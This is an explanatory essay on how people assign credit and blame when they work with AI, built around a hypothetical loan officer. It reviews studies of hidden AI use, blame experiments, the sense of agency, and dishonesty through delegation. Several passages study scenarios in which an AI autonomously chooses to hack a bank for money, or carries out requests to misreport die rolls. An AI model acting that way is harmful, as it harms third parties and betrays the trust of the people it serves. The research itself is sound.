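Both stories come from a single Business Insider report and give the workers' side. They show how credit might shift from a worker to AI in an office, but not how often this happens. Aubrey's manager may also have had a motive that has little to do with how people naturally judge AI. A manager at a company that wants results from its AI spending has a reason to say that Claude built a project in a minute rather than that an analyst spent a year on it.

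### Public credit for mathematical proofs

The problem was more public in mathematics in 2026, when AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie the same distance apart. Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?* points out that there was no single mathematician to congratulate, although people had guided the search and the AI had learned from human work.

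Two results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, received very different public credit. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

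In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes a proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge that the same kind of breakdown can happen without any outside force. They had a lot of help from AI, but they released the result under their own names on 20 November.

AI companies have a commercial reason to present a proof as the work of their agents, while mathematicians want their names on their proofs for professional reasons. The credit therefore depends partly on who announces the result, and may be a poor guide to what the people and the AI each did. The dispute over the September result is also mainly about which people had the idea, and describing the result as the work of 10,000 agents doesn't settle that.

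### Why workers hide their use of AI

Workers expect the penalty. In another of Reif's experiments, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier and more replaceable, and said they would be less likely to disclose the tool.

Workers have good reason to worry that their AI use will count against them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when an HR manager would see how much they had used it. Some of them later scored 20 other workers based on their accuracy and AI use, and could earn money by predicting who would do well in a second job. They gave lower scores to heavier AI users, even though they had been through the same kind of evaluation themselves. This may not be simple prejudice, since someone who reaches 80% accuracy with little help may know more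 than someone who needed a lot of it.

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), some participants chose to punish people who had used a language model for a task, giving up some of their own money to reduce those people's earnings.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls most when someone else exposes a worker's AI use, so hiding it is risky. But if disclosure lowered trust in a worker by ten points and exposure lowered it by twenty, a worker who cared only about trust would do better to hide AI use whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. In many office jobs, the chance is probably much lower than that.

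Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that roughly three in four American knowledge workers say they talk about their AI use with their manager and peers. In the software company's experiment, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if that colleague disclosed using AI, even though the output was identical.

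Younger workers seem more likely to hide their AI use. An Imperial College London survey of 2,000 British workers found that 29% of Generation Z staff used AI without their employer's knowledge, compared with 6% of baby boomers (reported by CDR in *Nejdřív se báli říct „nevím“*, 2026). About a quarter of the young workers feared that colleagues would think less of them for using it.

Requiring workers to disclose AI use can discourage them from using it. Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, told reporters that his engineers stopped using AI when they had to attribute its contributions, because they did not want to share credit for their best work. If AI would have improved that work, the requirement gave the company clearer records but worse results.

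Other workers exaggerate their AI use. ITPro's *Faking it* reports a survey of 1,000 American workers by the analytics firm Visier, in which 48% admitted to overstating their AI use or expertise. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* cites another survey, in which 39% had highlighted their AI use to managers despite believing it hadn't helped. What workers say about their AI use therefore depends partly on whether their boss rewards or punishes it.

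Honest workers can also misreport what AI contributed, because they may not have noticed it. Kashif Imteyaz, a doctoral student who works with Riedl, told Northeastern Global News that after a long exchange with a chatbot, it is very hard to tell which ideas were one's own.

All this makes it harder to work out afterwards who decided what. One of Ruth's colleagues, for example, might secretly paste mortgage applications into a public chatbot and sign off its answers as his own. If the chatbot treats parental leave as a break in employment, and he refuses an applicant because of it, her complaint will look to the bank like a case of one officer's poor judgement. The bank will send him on a training course, with no reason to check his other files for the chatbot's mistake or ask who else is using it.

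## Who is blamed when a person and an AI fail together?

Ruth and the model both played a part in refusing the nurse. Experiments on shared failures like this one seem to contradict each other. In some, people hold a human more responsible when the teammate is an AI rather than another person, while in others they blame the AI far more than the person using it. Much of the conflict comes from the comparisons researchers chose. People usually blame a human more than an AI that did the same thing, but they also blame whoever made the harmful choice, and in some stories that is the AI.

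### More responsibility with an AI teammate

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. In all four, the human's share of the responsibility was higher with an AI teammate. The first was the lending experiment, in which an AI teammate added seven points to participants' own share.

In the second, 602 people judged a bank worker called Employee 1. In one version, the worker's team had falsified customers' financial details, so that customers received loans they could not afford. Employee 1's average share of responsibility was 64.59 with an AI teammate and 51.42 with a human one. (A summary table in the paper lists this gap as 14.17 points, but 13.17 fits the rest of the analysis better.) In the other version, the team had only put the wrong numbers on some files, so another team had to work some overtime. The shares were similar, at 64.96 with an AI teammate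 and 53.83 with a human one.

People also blamed themselves more when their teammate was an AI. In the third experiment, participants who imagined approving unaffordable loans assigned themselves 58.85 points when working with an AI and 48.49 when working with a colleague. The fourth experiment compared "you" with a stranger called Jo. Participants blamed themselves eight to ten points less than they blamed Jo, but an AI teammate still added about ten points to their own share and nine to Jo's.

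Nyilasy and colleagues did not publish an analysis plan in advance, and their first result was only just significant (p = 0.036). The later results were much stronger and all in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The single slider is a bigger concern, because a higher score for the human could mean that participants saw more fault in the human or less in the AI. Participants also had no way to blame a manager or a software vendor.

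People also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the falsification story, most answers were near the middle of the slider when both members of the team were human. With an AI teammate, the spread was about twice as wide.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split the responsibility evenly, because nothing in the stories showed who had made the mistake. But participants could reasonably have assumed that someone who works with an AI has a duty to check its output, while two colleagues of equal rank have no duty to check each other's work. If so, giving the human another ten points of responsibility was a sensible guess about what the job required.

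Evidence from many other settings supports the general direction. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. On average, participants assigned less responsibility to the artificial partner, with a medium-sized difference. But the participants dealt with the partner themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about how outsiders such as the nurse assign responsibility. The studies in the statistical analysis also date from 2003 to 2024, so many of the partners were much simpler than current AI.

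### When the AI chooses the crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, uses stories about bank hacking. In the first experiment, participants blamed the AI much more than the user who had asked it to make money. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided.

In one version, Henry tells the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale out of 100, giving Henry an average of 86.7 and the AI 47.4. In another version, Henry only asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it decides to hack the bank. His average fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7.

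In a third version, Henry mentions that he needs money for a political campaign, and the AI decides by itself to seek money and influence. He still received 49.4 points, which is high given how little he did. He was the only person in the story, so anyone who wanted to blame a human could only blame him.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. Another 160 people read stories in which the AI gave the instructions and Henry hacked the bank. The table combines their answers with those from the first two versions above to show the average blame for a human and an AI in the same role.

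| Role in the story | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other to make money quickly | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack the bank to get the money | 94 | 74 |

In every role, the human received 20 to 40 points more than an AI that had done the same thing. The size of the gaps is less certain than their direction, because the two groups of participants took part in separate experiments and the second group was about seven years older on average.

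These results fit with the lending studies better than they first appear to. Participants blamed the AI more than Henry only when the AI had chosen the crime and he had not. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't specify who had made the mistake, and their participants tended to blame the human. The AI's actions also matter. The AI in Henry's case robbed a bank, whereas the assistant in the driving experiment gave a correct warning before the crash.

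### Perceived autonomy

Both teams explain their results largely by perceived autonomy, which is how much freedom observers think a person or an AI had to choose what to do. People tend to blame others less when they seem to have had little choice. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that Volkswagen's mechanics drew less blame for the company's emissions scandal than the executives who had pressured them. An AI may seem even more constrained than a mechanic, because people wrote its instructions and set its limits. Its human teammate seems to be the one who could have questioned the result or refused to go along with it.

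To test this, Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants in their second experiment how much autonomy each teammate had. These ratings statistically accounted for 5.33 of the 12.15 points that an AI teammate added to the human's share of responsibility, or a little under half. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because participants rated autonomy right after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders between the same two teammates. Someone who had put most of the responsibility on the human might have rated the human as more autonomous simply to be consistent.

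Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's freedom directly, but other details of their stories changed with it. They describe Henry as "malicious" in the story where he orders the hack, while in the others he has done nothing illegal. His lower blame in those stories could therefore come from his innocence as much as from the AI's autonomy. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method made almost no difference to either party's blame. The AI's autonomy may affect blame mainly when it extends to the harmful choice itself.

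*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) tested a case much closer to Ruth's. Its 300 participants read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. They held the human reviewer less responsible when the AI did more of the work.

In the middle version, the AI recommended a decision and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation. Participants still held the reviewer more responsible than the AI, by 4.44 to 3.22 on seven-point scales. They held the AI more responsible only when it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors.

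Ruth's formal role matches the middle version, but with forty files a day and a form for every override, her actual work is closer to the last one. The AI's task, the reviewer's authority and the chances to step in all changed together in the experiment, so it can't show which matters most. The participants were also all aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city.

Beliefs about a machine's autonomy may be hard to change. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) told some participants that a hospital's AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This description did not have the intended effect on how autonomous the system seemed, so the researchers dropped the comparison. Telling the nurse that the bank's model "learns from data" might also have little effect on how autonomous the model seems.

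### Who else there is to blame

Ruth, the vendor and the head of lending can all be at fault, so it matters whether hearing about one party changes how people judge another. Carro and Lagnado tested this by adding the AI's developer to two of their stories.

In the story where Henry orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave Henry 87.5 points of blame, the developer 77.8 and the AI 49.2. Henry's and the AI's scores were almost the same without the developer, so blaming the developer did not excuse the malicious user.

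Participants did blame the innocent Henry less when they also read that the developer had failed to test the system properly. In the story where the AI chose to hack the bank, his blame was about 36 points, compared with about 50 in the earlier experiment. It fell even though the new version gave participants another reason to blame him, because he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's blame changed much less.

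Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a person affects only how people judge the other humans involved. Their last experiment suggests that adding a non-human party can also change how people judge the humans. They split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack the bank, Henry's blame fell from 49.7 points to 28.2, although he had done the same thing and participants could rate every party as highly as they liked.

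One possible reason is that a longer list makes each part look smaller. If so, a bank could make Ruth's part look smaller by describing its lending software as two systems instead of one. The list also matters in court. A mock-juror experiment has tested what happens when jurors cannot assign fault to the AI.

In three experiments with 1,153 participants, Lima and colleagues asked people to rate separately how much blame an AI, its developer and its user deserved. In the stories, an AI rejects a job applicant or decides that a hospital patient is not urgent. The "user" was the company or hospital that had adopted the system, so its closest equivalent in the nurse's case is the bank, not Ruth.

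Participants blamed both developers and users heavily, but for somewhat different reasons. Blame for the developer rose most when the AI gave a discriminatory reason, such as Taylor being a woman, while blame for the hospital rose most when Taylor died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people assigned blame according to what each party controlled, since a developer decides how the system explains itself and a hospital decides where to use it. By that logic, people would blame the vendor for how the model treats parental leave and the bank for letting it affect mortgages.

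An ordinary explanation, such as a lack of experience, did not change how much participants blamed anyone. Some supporters of explainable AI hope explanations will make it clearer which humans are responsible. These results do not suggest that the one-line explanation on Ruth's screen would do this, at least for the public.

How much participants blamed the AI depended most on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who focused on the machine's role blamed it about as much as the developer and user, while those who rejected the idea gave it almost no blame. An average score near the middle, like some of those for Henry's AI, can therefore come from two groups with opposing views. People who blamed the machine blamed its developer no less, and if anything slightly more.

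### A human-like AI and two ways to measure blame

Companies might escape blame if people saw AI as having a mind of its own. Joo tested this in two experiments, which had different results because they measured blame differently.

In one study, 163 people read about an AI that gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines, one that censored important news, or both. Some participants read a version that described the AI as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated the human-like AI's fault at 3.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for the plain one. The company's fault rating was slightly higher with the human-like AI (6.04 against 5.63), but that difference was not significant.

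The other experiment involved an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Joo asked 101 people to divide the responsibility among the AI, the team managing it, the programmer, the company and the government. Making the AI human-like raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

The second result may not show scapegoating, because the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce another party's. With separate scales, there was no sign that the company was blamed less. Both changes in the second experiment were also only just significant in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass. Even the human-like AI received far less blame than the company.

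Differences between the AIs may explain why Joo's results seem to conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, who found that how much of a mind people saw in a teammate did not explain why they shifted responsibility to the human. Nyilasy and colleagues used an unnamed lending system, whereas Joo's AI was a character with hobbies. In the second experiment, Joo also described the AI as one that "can make intentional decisions", which is close to autonomy. That description may have raised blame by making the AI seem freer, and the hobbies may have added little.

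### Responsibility on a scale and punishment in money

The participants in these blame experiments lost nothing by blaming someone. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and Ivan Soraperra, made participants pay to do so. People chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from another participant or GPT-4 to be selfish or generous.

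A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person who had made it, and each point spent took three from that person. The points were worth real money, and the researchers had preregistered their predictions about punishment.

Judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who were selfish without any advice. They spent 4.35 on those who had followed selfish advice from a human and 4.33 on those who had followed it from an AI, so selfish advice from either source reduced the punishment by about a fifth. Judges punished people who were selfish after receiving generous advice more than those who had received no advice, and again it made no significant difference whether a human or an AI had written the advice.

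This is consistent with the lending studies, in which having an AI teammate raised the human's share of the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues compared AI teammates with human ones and didn't test people working alone. Following an AI's advice may reduce a person's blame somewhat compared with deciding alone, but no more than following a colleague's advice would.

Judges assigned about two points less responsibility, out of 100, to an AI adviser than to a human one, but they did not punish people who had followed an AI more heavily than people who had followed a human. Leib and her colleagues suggest that judges may not have wanted to pay for extra punishment, or may have answered the responsibility question in a way that sounded good. The two measures also differed, because judges had to divide responsibility between the person and the adviser but could punish only the person.

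The two-point difference in responsibility may be too small to have produced a detectable difference in punishment. When people followed selfish advice, judges shifted about 37 points of responsibility to the adviser and reduced the punishment by roughly one point. At that rate, shifting another two points would reduce the punishment by about 0.06 points. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of a whole point, so they would probably have missed an effect that small. The responsibility question was also exploratory, which makes the two-point difference itself less certain.

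### How people might judge Ruth

Four features of these experiments do most to explain why their results differ, and each would affect how people judge Ruth.

| What moves blame | Example from the experiments | Likely effect on Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | Human responsibility fell as the AI did more of the work (Liu and Li) | Less blame if people know about the queue and the override form |
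| The comparison | An AI teammate raised the human's share compared with a human teammate (Nyilasy and colleagues), but selfish AI advice reduced punishment compared with no advice (Leib and her colleagues) | More blame than if a colleague had recommended the refusal, but perhaps less than if she had decided alone |
| The parties available | An innocent user's blame fell when a careless developer joined the story (Carro and Lagnado) | Less blame if people hear about the vendor and the head of lending |
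| The measure | A company's blame fell only when shares had to add up to 100% (Joo) | Survey results may differ depending on whether people divide the blame or rate each party separately |

If the nurse's refusal letter carries Ruth's name and doesn't mention the model, the nurse will probably judge Ruth as someone who decided alone. If a newspaper later reports that the model misread parental leave, readers can blame the software, and perhaps the vendor, for a specific mistake. They may also learn that Ruth had the payslips and could have rejected the recommendation, which would make her look more like the reviewer in Liu and Li's middle version than like the innocent Henry.

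None of the experiments tested someone in exactly Ruth's position, with good evidence against the AI's recommendation but little time to act on it. Nyilasy and colleagues suspect that the effect they found could reverse if people read that the human had to follow strict procedures, or that the AI had broad authority to decide. If they are right, Ruth's best defence would be to explain how the override process works, though this may sound like an excuse coming from the person under suspicion.

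The way the bank investigates can also affect the result. If its complaint form offers only "staff error" and "system error" as causes, it has much the same problem as the two-ended slider, and it leaves out the head of lending. An investigator who rated Ruth, the vendor and the head of lending separately could find serious fault with all three.

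## Do people who decide with AI feel responsible for the result?

Ruth's own sense of responsibility matters because a loan officer who feels responsible for a refusal has a reason to check the payslips first. Experiments suggest that people often feel less ownership of work they did with AI, and that they blame the AI for some of their mistakes while taking credit for their successes. The reasons are less clear, and there is little direct evidence that people hand decisions to AI to escape blame.

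### Keeping the credit and passing on the blame

Self-serving attribution is the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame outside causes for failure, as when a student credits hard work for passing an exam but blames the questions for failing one. The tendency doesn't depend on AI. In an experiment in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, people did a task involving vision and movement, in which errors could come from their own performance or from something outside it. They could generally tell the difference, but they still tended to blame the environment for mistakes and credit themselves for successes.

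People tend to credit themselves for good results and blame outside causes for bad ones, and AI gives them one more outside cause to blame. This self-serving attribution therefore predicts nearly the reverse of the credit claim. Ruth would be expected to credit her own judgement for the baker's loan and blame the model for the nurse's refusal, even as the head of lending praises the model for the loan.

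The lending experiments don't fit this prediction, since people who imagined a failure took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues also found that an AI teammate didn't significantly change how much the story threatened participants' sense of self-worth. But an imagined failure may not hurt enough to make people defend themselves, so people who have just got something wrong are a better test.

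### Students with ChatGPT

For *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Shaowei Ren asked 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university to give a first and then a final answer to 24 multiple-choice questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. A second consulted ChatGPT between the two answers, and a third did the same but also had to complete a short reflection exercise. Students then learned whether they were right and rated the causes of the result.

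ChatGPT's final recommendation was wrong about a third of the time. Students who used it without the reflection exercise accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations. They were also 7.7 points out of 100 more confident in their final answers than students working alone. Their greater confidence may have been justified, since they got 72.4% of the questions right, compared with 65.8% for the other group.

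To measure self-serving attribution, Ren asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how much each result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. The average of the first two ratings is the internal score, and the average of the last two is the external score. The attribution-bias index combines them:

index = ½ × [(internal − external, after correct answers) + (external − internal, after wrong answers)]

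The index equals the average of how far the internal score falls and how far the external score rises from success to failure. A student who gives the same ratings after right and wrong answers scores zero, however much credit they claim. The index ranges from −6 to 6.

The exercise halved the index, which averaged 0.42 for students who used ChatGPT without the exercise and 0.21 for those who did it. Both figures are small. Even without the exercise, students' ratings shifted by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

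Some of that shift may also be accurate, since a student who follows bad advice and gets the question wrong has good reason to blame the advice. Ren's figures for accuracy and acceptance imply that about three-quarters of the wrong answers in the group without the exercise followed wrong advice from ChatGPT, compared with about half in the group with it. Students who did the exercise therefore had less reason to blame ChatGPT, which could explain part of the fall in the index even if they judged themselves no more fairly.

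The index also makes little sense for students who had no AI to blame, so Ren compared only the two groups with ChatGPT. The experiment can't show whether AI makes people more self-serving than they would be with a textbook or a friend.

At least one of the published figures must be wrong. Ren reports that the group without the exercise gave the same final answer as ChatGPT on 59% of questions. Given how much wrong advice they accepted, that would limit their accuracy to about 51%, well below the reported 72.4%. The exact numbers therefore remain uncertain until another team repeats the experiment.

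### What the reflection exercise asked

Before giving a final answer, students in the third group had to write down their own reason for it, separate from what the AI had told them. They also had to identify which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence and not just on fluent writing, and say what would make them reject the AI's recommendation.

The exercise added about 18 seconds per question and cut the students' acceptance of wrong advice from 62.4% to 39.7%. They still followed ChatGPT's correct advice at a similarly high rate, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of it. They also had a better idea of its influence on them. The correlation between how much they said they had relied on ChatGPT and how often they agreed with it was 0.51, compared with 0.24 without the exercise.

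At the same pace, the exercise would take Ruth about twelve minutes a day for forty files. Asking what evidence supported the model's recommendation might well have led her to recheck the nurse's payslips. But Ruth needs a supervisor's signature to reject a recommendation, whereas the students could reject ChatGPT's advice freely. The students also did the exercise in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether someone would still think about the questions after six months of answering them.

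### Feeling less in control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. People can feel in control when they aren't, or feel powerless when their own actions are the main cause of what happens. For example, Ruth can overrule the model, but she may not feel that the outcome is up to her.

The sense of agency depends partly on whether the outcome matches what the person intended. Researchers sometimes measure it through time perception, because people tend to perceive a shorter gap between an action and its effect when they acted voluntarily. This works for pressing a button and hearing a tone, but it is much less clear that it could measure Ruth's sense of agency over a mortgage refusal whose effects appear weeks later.

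The theory paper *Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects the sense of agency to psychological ownership. Drawing on earlier research, they say that people come to feel something is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it well and putting something of themselves into it. Letting AI produce the work can reduce all three, although directing and revising the AI's output can restore some of them.

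Hong and colleagues predict that people who feel less agency over a piece of work will also feel less obliged to explain and stand behind it, even when their duties and authority stay the same. Nobody has tested this prediction for creative work with AI. They also stress that people keep this duty even when they feel it less. A manager who approves an email written by a secretary may not feel like its author, but still has to answer for sending it.

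Liu and Li's legal-decision experiment seems to support the idea that AI weakens ownership. As the AI's role grew across three versions of a story, ratings of how much the decision was the human reviewer's own fell from 5.66 to 4.70 to 3.88 out of 7, and ratings of the reviewer's control fell from 5.07 to 3.32. But participants were rating a fictional reviewer, so these figures don't show how a real reviewer would feel.

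The stories also largely contained the answer to whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement. In the first version, the AI only found and organised documents, while the reviewer assessed the evidence independently and made the recommendation. In the last, the AI did most of the analysis. Asking participants this question was therefore close to asking whether they had understood the story. Liu and Li acknowledge this overlap and don't claim that lower ownership caused people to hold the reviewer less responsible.

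*Delegated Minds* reports a writing experiment in which people with an AI assistant felt less ownership and less responsibility. This is better evidence because the participants did the task themselves.

### Approving instead of choosing

Ruth mostly approves what the model recommends. If she felt she had too little control, the bank might try giving her more options, but an experiment with postcards suggests this may not help much.

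In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards each, as if they were visiting New York. Participants wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI-written card, chose one of three AI-written cards, and received one with no choice. For each card, they rated who had controlled the content and whether the text should belong to them or to the AI.

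People felt more in control when they could edit than when they could only choose. Choosing among three cards did not give them a detectably greater sense of control than receiving one, though with only 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

Editing had less effect on ownership. People felt more ownership of a card they had written themselves than of any AI-written card, but their ownership ratings did not differ significantly among the three kinds of AI-written card. People who felt more in control tended to feel more ownership, though the relationship was modest. On scales of about 100 points, an extra 10 points of control went with about 2 more points of ownership.

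If lending works the same way, offering Ruth three recommendations instead of one would add little to her sense of control. Letting her correct how the model treated the nurse's leave and rerun the application would be closer to editing, and might add more.

### Seeing the AI as an agent

People may also feel less responsible because they see the AI as another decision-maker. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) write in *Rethinking personhood and agency* that people who see an AI as more of an agent tend to feel less agency themselves, even when their actual control hasn't changed. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Ciardo and colleagues in which people working on a task with a robot felt less agency when they saw the robot as acting intentionally.

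Hong and colleagues also predict that a weak sense of agency will reduce how answerable people feel more when the AI seems like an intentional contributor, but this is untested. If they are right, a lending assistant that chats with Ruth and argues for its recommendation could do more than a plain score to weaken her sense that she made the decision.

A weaker feeling of agency doesn't necessarily change what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally said they accepted responsibility when operating one. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to take back control in an emergency. Their sense of agency didn't significantly influence whether they intended to take over. Ruth could sincerely say she is responsible for every refusal and still stop checking the files because the model is usually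 right.

### Signing work that doesn't feel like one's own

Participants in Draxler and colleagues' study uploaded their postcards to a blog and filled in the author's name. Most felt that the AI-written cards belonged more to the AI, but for each kind of card, only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author. The researchers call it the AI ghostwriter effect when people don't feel that they own or wrote a text but don't publicly credit the AI.

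The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where 71 of 96 people credited the AI. They chose from a list of possible authors that included "AI" and "GPT-3" instead of filling in a blank box, so some people in the first experiment may have left the AI out because they didn't think to name it. The second experiment also used only cards that participants had received with no choice, although few people had credited the AI for such cards in the first experiment either.

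The same 96 people also received a card supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 of them credited a human writer. Some participants thought not crediting a person would be hurtful or unfair, while others compared AI to a word processor. One person in the first experiment wrote that AI "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say".

Putting one's name on a text claims the credit, but it also tells readers whom to blame. This is consistent with self-serving attribution, because Draxler and colleagues asked for a name before anything could go wrong, whereas Ren asked students to explain results they already knew. Someone could sign an AI-written report and later blame the AI when a client finds a mistake. The stakes were low for the postcards, though, and people may think harder about signing a report that could get them fired.

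### Cheating through a machine

If delegating a task makes people feel less responsible, they may be more willing to do something wrong through a machine than to do it themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in a series of experiments.

Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. The second, with 801 people, let those with access to a program choose whether to use it. The results were very similar.

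| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| By rules | Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they directed a program with examples or goals, which let them get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. Someone who turns the dial towards profit can plausibly deny telling the program to misreport anything.

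The 15% figure exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers counted participants as partial cheaters, not as honest, if they set the dial even one notch from full accuracy towards profit. But the main results also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls.

Plausible deniability can't fully explain the drop in honesty, because honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, and a rule to report every roll of one as a six is hard to deny. The researchers hadn't expected this result. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but could draw no clear conclusion from the answers. The experiments therefore show that people cheated more through some machines, but not that they felt less responsible for it.

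Being able to give vague instructions may matter more than whether the helper is a machine. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people did ask the AI to cheat slightly more. They wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human.

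The head of lending at Ruth's bank is like the person setting the dial. He can choose a cut-off that reduces defaults without telling anyone to turn down applicants who took parental leave. Ruth has to send the nurse a refusal, so it is harder for her to overlook what the decision does.

### Delegating to avoid blame

People might even hand a decision to AI because they expect to escape the blame for it. A direct test would offer the same choice to people who could face blame and people who couldn't, and compare how many delegated. Köbis and colleagues didn't run this test, but their second experiment provides some indirect evidence.

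The researchers had expected more people to use the program when it offered more plausible deniability. Instead, about half used it whether they had to give it rules, examples or a goal. This counts against the idea that people were trying to avoid blame. But each person saw only one kind of program and could earn no more than 60 cents, so they had little reason to think strategically about blame.

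Older research suggests that people sometimes use human agents to be selfish on their behalf. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people tended to choose agents who would give away the least money. But as the paper's title indicates, delegating to artificial agents can also make people behave more generously.

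In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed an average of 41% of their decisions to a language model when their partners couldn't tell. Their motive is unclear, since they may have been curious or wanted to save effort. When partners knew the model was deciding, they were about equally generous whether the other person had chosen to delegate or the model had taken over at random. At least in these games, partners didn't seem to punish people for choosing to delegate.

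Relying on AI can also give people some protection, as it did for those who followed selfish advice in Leib and her colleagues' experiment. A human adviser protected them just as much, but blaming a colleague can damage a working relationship. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* argues that shifting responsibility to AI is attractive because people can do it without observing the usual social norms, and that colleagues may suspect AI users of doing this.

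Ruth has a reason to follow the model even when she doubts it. If she overrides its recommendation and the borrower defaults, the bank has a form with her name and reasons on it. If she follows the recommendation and the borrower defaults, she can say she did what the model recommended. The bank could check its records to see whether this affects its staff. If officers overrode the model less often after a colleague was reprimanded for a bad override, while the model and the mix of applications stayed the same, fear of blame would be a likely explanation.

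## How do organisations lose track of who decided?

Ruth follows the model partly because disagreeing takes more work and puts her name on a form. An organisation can turn advice into policy without anyone intending it, through small changes that each have a sensible reason, until staff at every level believe someone else is deciding. A well-documented example is the use of nH Predict, a program that estimated how long American patients would need nursing-home care. Physicians had the final say on whether insurance kept paying, but former employees say managers expected their staff to stick closely to the estimates.

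### From advice to default

Suppose Ruth's bank bought its model as a second opinion. Officers read the file, decided and then looked at the score. To save time, the bank later moved the score to the top of the screen. Ruth still has the same authority, but she now starts with a recommendation and looks for reasons to reject it.

Workers described this change in interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a study of 16 Americans who used AI systems in their jobs. A recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point, that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team, and that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending."

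Next, the bank asks for a written reason for every override. This is reasonable, since an officer could otherwise approve a friend's loan or refuse someone out of prejudice. But officers who agree with the model don't have to give a reason, so the bank records why people rejected recommendations but not why they accepted them. Overriding also takes time. Ruth handles forty files in an eight-hour day, which gives her 12 minutes for each. If the form and the signature take another 20 minutes, one override uses the time she would need for more than one and a half other applications.

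If officers accept 97 of every 100 recommendations, the head of lending may take this as 97 expert opinions in the model's favour, though some of those officers had no time to object. He may also decide that they can handle more files a day, which would leave them less time to check. A high rate of agreement alone can't show whether the model is good or nobody is checking it.

Finally, the bank starts to judge staff by how often they agree with the model. A manager notices that one officer overrides it more than her colleagues do and asks her why. Once her overrides affect her appraisal, she has to weigh each applicant's case against her own prospects, even though nobody has told her to refuse anyone.

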